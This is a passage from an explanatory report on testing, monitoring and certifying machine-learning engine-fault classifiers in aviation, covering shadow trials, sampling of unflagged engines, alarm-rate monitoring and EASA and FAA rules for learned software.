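A mechanic has to check whether each shadow alarm was real. Depending on the fault, the mechanic can look inside the engine with a borescope (a camera on a thin probe), swap the suspect sensor, or send an oil sample for analysis. The check should happen soon after the alarm, before routine maintenance removes the evidence. Ideally the mechanic should not know whether the classifier flagged the engine, because people who expect damage are more likely to report it.

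As with Honeywell's oil-pressure classifier, missed faults stay hidden because mechanics do not normally inspect engines that the classifier has not flagged. Suppose 40 of 2,000 engines have a fault, and the classifier flags 30 of them along with 20 healthy engines. If mechanics inspect only the 50 flagged engines, they find 30 faults. The airline then knows that the precision is 60 percent, but its records include only the faults that the classifier caught, not the 10 it missed.

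To estimate the detection rate, the airline also has to inspect some engines that the classifier did not flag. A random tenth of the 1,950 unflagged engines would contain, on average, one of the 10 missed faults. Since the sample is a tenth of the total, one fault found there represents about 10, which gives the correct detection rate of 30/40, or 75 percent. But there is a 35 percent chance that the 195 inspections would find none of the missed faults.

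The airline can improve the odds by sampling more heavily among engines whose scores were just below the threshold, where missed faults are more likely. To correct for the uneven sampling, each fault found counts as 1/*q* faults, where *q* is the probability that its engine was selected:

estimated missed faults = Σ 1/*q*ᵢ

If mechanics inspect every second engine in a group, each fault they find there counts as two. If they inspect every twentieth, each fault counts as 20. Engines with low scores still need some chance of inspection, because a classifier can give a low score to a type of fault that was not in its training data.

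Scheduled overhauls provide further evidence without extra dismantling. A workshop strips an engine after a certain number of flights regardless of what the classifier reported, so engineers can compare the workshop's findings with the classifier's log. Overhauls come too late to provide evidence on faults that grow quickly, and mechanics may have already replaced the faulty part.

It would be unethical to ignore the output when the unit indicates a fault that could endanger the aircraft, so a safety engineer should review such indications even in shadow operation. The team should list in advance the labels that need this review and record every case in which it changed the maintenance, since those engines are no longer part of an undisturbed trial.

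### False alarms in service: the F-35

Public records of false alarms from diagnostic systems in service are scarce. One figure is for ALIS, the maintenance and logistics software of the F-35 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that Representative Michael Turner told a hearing in April 2015 that its false-positive rate was 80 percent, a figure he got on a visit to maintainers. The Navy's acquisition chief, Sean Stackley, acknowledged that false positives were a "very real concern".

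The figure almost certainly means that four out of five alarms were false, a precision of 20 percent, because a system that flagged 80 percent of healthy parts would have been unusable. That precision is less extreme than it sounds. In the rare-fault example, a classifier that wrongly flags only one healthy flight in 1,000 has a precision of 8 percent. The figure is second-hand and comes without counts or a definition.

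There is no indication that the F-35's alarms involved machine learning. They also did not come only from on-board systems, since the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes ground servers at each squadron that process aircraft data to identify faults. The F-35 is therefore evidence of how conventional diagnostics can affect a maintenance crew's workload, but not of how a trained classifier would compare. Troubleshooting a false alarm counts as unscheduled maintenance in the F-35's reliability records, and repair shops sometimes find that a part the mechanics removed had not failed.

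No comparable figure seems to exist for a trained classifier on board an airliner engine, so an operator that fits such a classifier will have to measure its own figure.

### Monitoring after fitting

Once people act on the alarms, the operator can chart how many the fleet raises each month. Suppose it flies 5,000 engine-flights a month and expects a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or 5 alarms. If alarms are independent, 12 or more false alarms would occur in only about 0.5 percent of months at that rate, so 12 alarms is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A month with no alarms would occur about 0.7 percent of the time and is also worth investigating, because a fall in the readings can hide faults as well as prevent false alarms.

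A monthly limit can take months to detect a moderate change. If the true rate doubled to 10 alarms a month, the chance of reaching 12 in any one month would be only 30 percent. Adding up the excess over several months detects such changes sooner. The operator subtracts a reference value, such as 7, from each month's count and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. Counts of 9, 11, 8 and 11 would all stay under the monthly limit, but the total would climb from 2 to 6, 7 and 11. Engineers can choose the limit for the total by simulating several years of healthy months. They should count each engine once per episode, since one odd but healthy engine could otherwise push the total over its limit by itself.

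The inputs can change before the alarm rate does. The unit or a ground station can compare each sensor's average with its average during the shadow trial. With 5,000 flights a month, a statistical test would find differences too small to matter, so the limits for acceptable differences should depend on how much they affect the alarms. For a classifier with a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in its score raises the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and a shift of 0.3 raises it to 0.26 percent.

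If one engine's readings drift, it may have a fault, and the classifier should assess the readings as usual, but if readings shift across the whole fleet in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a software update, a new batch of sensors or a change in the weather.

Before anyone depends on the classifier, the operator should agree on the reasons for withdrawing it. Sensible reasons include a missed dangerous fault, an alarm count that stays above the limit after an investigation, a failed parity test, and a change to the engine controller that alters the classifier's inputs. After withdrawal, maintenance returns to fixed limits and scheduled inspections. The unit can go back to shadow operation, where it continues logging while engineers look for the cause.

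### Testing again after retraining

A retrained model is a new classifier, even if its design is the same, so engineers have to repeat the parity and timing tests and score it on data that neither version has used. They can then run both versions on the same live flights, with only the old one's results going to maintenance. Inspecting the engines on which the versions disagree is an efficient way to compare them, because engines that both flag or both pass don't help to show which is better. This comparison doesn't measure either version's absolute detection rate, since both may miss the same faults.

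When a new type of fault is added to the classifier in *LiteInception*, any test of the update has to run both of its networks in sequence. *LiteInception* presents it as an advantage that only the second network would need retraining, but the first has not trained on the new fault and may pass flights with that fault as healthy.

The labels for retraining are also biased if mechanics inspect only flagged engines. Every fault that the old classifier missed then enters the new training data as a healthy engine, and the new model learns to miss it as well. The new model would still score well on data labelled the same way, because those labels contain the same mistakes. The randomly selected unflagged engines therefore help both to estimate the detection rate and to provide training examples of faults that the old classifier missed.

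## What aviation regulators require

Even after a year of successful shadow operation, an airline cannot simply start relying on a classifier, because aviation authorities approve the equipment on an aircraft and oversee how airlines maintain it. In December 2026, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a complete set of rules for software that learns from data. As with any other system, both agencies first consider the harm that a wrong output could do.

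### How the consequences set the evidence

Engineers work out the worst effect of each possible failure and give the software a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives it has to meet under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. For large airliners, the usual scale is:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
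|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

The level of a fault classifier depends on how its labels are used. If it only advises a ground engineer, it may not need a level. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, proposes that tools whose outputs people fully and independently verify may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that the tool is dependable. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without checking it, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk.

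Mechanics check a maintenance classifier's alarms by inspecting the engine, but nobody checks the label "healthy". This matters little while scheduled inspections continue. An airline that inspects less often because the classifier keeps labelling engines healthy is relying on unchecked labels. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and only the classifier would catch it. If the classifier detects 90 percent of cases, one fault goes unnoticed every million hours on average. That rate is acceptable if the fault's effect is classed as major, but ten times too high if it is classed as hazardous. Meeting the hazardous limit would require a detection rate of 99 percent, and demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take 299 faults without a miss.

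False alarms in the cockpit can also be dangerous, because a crew might shut down a sound engine. One false alarm in 1,000 two-hour flights is one every 2,000 flight hours. If each counted as a major failure, that would be 50 times the permitted rate, and showing by test that a classifier met the limit would take 300,000 flight hours without a false alarm. A message that only requests an inspection after landing would have to meet a much easier target.

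Engine makers normally develop control software to level A, because every engine on the aircraft runs the same program and one error could affect them all. A classifier whose label changed the fuel flow would probably have a high level too, and testing cannot demonstrate failure rates low enough for that level. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. EASA also does not lower a component's level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

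EASA also classifies AI systems by their authority. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. A classifier that advises a mechanic and one that sends messages to the cockpit are both Level 1, although a wrong cockpit message can do more harm. A classifier that adjusted the engine automatically would be Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely the crew could supervise it.

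### What DO-178C does not check

Under DO-178C, programmers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements. At levels A to C they also measure how much of the code the tests run, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. This process works well for a fixed temperature limit, because a reviewer can read the limit in the requirement and find the same number in the program.

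A requirement such as "detect a stuck bleed valve" does not correspond to any particular weight in a classifier. The linear classifier in the SR-30 study adds 12 weighted readings and compares the total with a threshold. Two recordings, one on each side of the threshold, run every line of the program. If half the training labels had been wrong, the weights would be wrong too, but the code would be the same and the tests would still cover all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly note that a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage of a neural network because every neuron takes part in every calculation.

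DO-178C applies to the program that runs the model, and its tests with abnormal inputs should catch errors such as overflow. However, it does not provide a way to find errors in the training data or the learning process. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the additional planned steps to find and correct such errors and to show that the model performs well enough on new data.

### What EASA asks for, and which tests could provide it

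EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases the work on a concept paper from 2024 that sets out numbered objectives for developers. The final wording may differ, but the main demands are clear enough to match with tests:

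| Demand | Test that could meet it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | Count the engines of each class in every combination of conditions | Showing that each variable covers its range separately |
| Correct, representative data | Have a second person relabel a random sample and compare it with inspection findings | Copying labels from the maintenance log |
| Independent test data | Hold out whole aircraft, ideally in a blind test | Holding out random windows |
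| Adequate performance | Set targets in advance and publish counts and intervals for each fault | One accuracy figure |
| Robustness | Inject drift, stuck readings and dropouts, and leave out whole fault types | Adding random noise only |
| Faithful installation | Run parity and hardware-in-the-loop tests | Scoring only the workstation version |
| Monitoring in service | Chart alarms and inputs, and inspect some unflagged engines | Counting alarms only |

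**Operating conditions.** EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. The operational design domain is more detailed and, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), must give the ranges and distributions of the operating parameters. Developers use it to judge whether their data are complete and to decide what the model should do outside that domain. For an engine, it might list altitude, airspeed, air temperature, shaft speed, engine age and the sensors fitted. A classifier trained on N-CMAPSS, which lacks takeoff data, would have to withhold its label during takeoff.

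Checking each variable separately can hide gaps. A data set may include hot airports and high airports but no airport that is both. Dividing altitude, temperature, power and engine age into four bands each gives 256 combinations, some of them impossible. Healthy airline flights could fill most of the possible ones, but seeded faults would fill very few. The faults in NASA's VIPR programme, for example, all come from ground tests. A developer who pooled these with airline flights might appear to have covered the whole domain without a single example of a fault in flight.

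EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal requires data sets to be independent of each other. If a classifier is meant for a whole fleet, the sets should have no engines in common, to prevent leakage.

**Performance on new data.** One objective in the concept paper calls for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model could do on new data. Developers can combine extensive testing with theory. One classical bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its true error, with 95 percent confidence, is

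gap ≤ √{[*d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln(80)] / *n*}

where *n* is the number of independent training examples and *d* measures the classifier's flexibility. For a linear classifier with 12 inputs, *d* is 13. With 20 independent engines, the bound is 126 percentage points, which is no limit at all. With 1,000 engines it is 29 points, and with a million it is still 1.3 points. A held-out test of 3,000 independent flights without a false alarm establishes a limit of 0.1 percent on the false-alarm rate, so for a fault classifier the test is far more informative than this kind of theory.

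**Learning in service.** EASA told Halldale that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. This would probably rule out methods such as AdaBN, which keeps adjusting a model to live data. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a classifier that sets a baseline from each engine's first ten flights. Its weights stay fixed, but the same readings can get different labels on two engines. A developer planning to use such a classifier should raise the question with EASA early.

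Developers and inspectors need enough insight into a model to find the cause of an error, and users need to understand its output. A list of the readings that contributed most to an alarm would help a mechanic see where to look and recognise a false alarm caused by a drifting sensor.

### The second proposal and the EU AI Act

The first proposal contains general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. A second will connect these to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA planned to issue the second in 2026. EASA's list of regulations to amend includes the initial airworthiness regulation, which governs the approval of aircraft and engines, and the continuing airworthiness regulation, which governs maintenance. An on-board classifier would come mainly under the initial airworthiness regulation,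 and a ground tool under the continuing airworthiness one.

Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not responded to them by September and that the second proposal was still to come. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August.

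The work is linked to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules for AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A developer of an approved engine component would therefore meet these requirements mainly through EASA's rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU Council had approved simpler versions of some AI rules, but in September EASA still described Article 108 as the link to the Act. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a classifier for a fighter engine would fall outside it.

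### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C for conventional software, so a developer can use the same evidence in Europe and the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The standard treats the model and its data processing as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", which for a fault classifier would include scaling and windowing. Developers first define the unit's requirements, manage the data, and train and verify the model. They then implement the unit under existing standards such as DO-178C and check that the installed version still performs as the trained one did. Here "validation" means checking that the requirements are right, whereas machine-learning engineers use the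 word for tuning a model on separate data.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits its first issue to supervised learning, with no learning after installation, and to level C or below. It leaves out information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

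Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two agencies had different concerns about the draft. EASA worried that it would come too late to support the European rules and wanted it to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA objected that it concentrates more on the development process than on the finished model. That objection is reasonable for fault classifiers, since a team could document every step carefully and still produce a classifier that fails on new engines. But testing the finished model cannot replace control of the process, because few developers will ever have enough faulty engines to test it thoroughly.

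### The US approach

The FAA has started with individual projects and plans to develop broader standards from them. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and begins with learned AI in low-risk uses. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an "issue paper".

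Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots decide whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy its requirements.

The example is encouraging for makers of advisory systems, but a fault classifier would be harder to assess. Collins's network replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. With a fault classifier, someone has to inspect the engine to find out whether the label was right.

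In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system:

- how closely the output matches the expected output, which the FAA calls "precision", though it is unrelated to the share of alarms that are real
- the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error
- the statistical confidence in the result
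- the sensitivity to small changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

A linear classifier's sensitivity to sensor error is easy to calculate. In the rounding example, one sensor had a weight of 0.64 and the alarm threshold was 3.09. If that sensor read one standard deviation too high, the score would rise by 0.64 and the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. An engineer could use this to set a limit on the sensor's drift.

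When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025, the roadmap prescribed no detailed certification rules. The joint standard is still a draft, so a US applicant has to agree on most of the evidence with the regulator case by case.

### Objections from industry and pilots

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the US and Europe do not agree on a process, companies will have to certify products twice, and the cost could make learned systems uneconomic. They want both agencies to accept the joint standard, recognise each other's findings and run pilot projects together. Certifying a fault classifier twice would be especially expensive if one agency required seeded-fault tests that the other did not, because those tests need a real engine.

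The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is more concerned about authority. In comments to Halldale, it argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and that the rules should not appear to give AI even limited operational authority. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. The objection about authority applies mainly to Level 2 systems and has little force against systems that only advise mechanics.

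EASA agrees that learned models should meet the same level of safety as conventional software, but using the same procedures for both would not work. DO-178C alone would either exclude learned models or allow approval of a correct program with badly learned weights.

The association also warns that an AI system may invent an answer outside its operational design domain without alerting the user. A fault classifier without a reject option does this when given an unfamiliar fault. The association wants pilots' collective consent to be required for the use of data they generate, and it wants pilots to share in any commercial benefit. Engine recordings show how a crew handled the throttles, so an airline that stores raw readings for a shadow trial could face these demands.

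EASA's formal replies were still pending in September, but it has publicly answered some of the criticism. It told Halldale that it had limited the criticality of AI systems and excluded continuous learning to keep innovation within manageable boundaries. In its conference paper, it says that a human "in the loop" also needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system. This partly meets the pilots' concern, but EASA still plans to allow Level 2 systems that make decisions automatically under supervision. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA does not expect to approve any before 2035.

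### Approvals so far

No regulator is known to have approved a learned engine-fault classifier for on-board use. One may have done so without publicity, since companies rarely publish the details of certification projects. The early candidates for approval that companies and regulators have discussed perform other tasks. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected Europe's first approvals to be for runway-overrun alerts and then for systems that detect other aircraft.

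Honeywell's oil-pressure classifier runs on the ground, and people review its results. Under current plans, a maker that wants to move such a classifier on board would have the best chance of approval with a fixed model used only to request inspections, with the existing limits and scheduled checks left in place.
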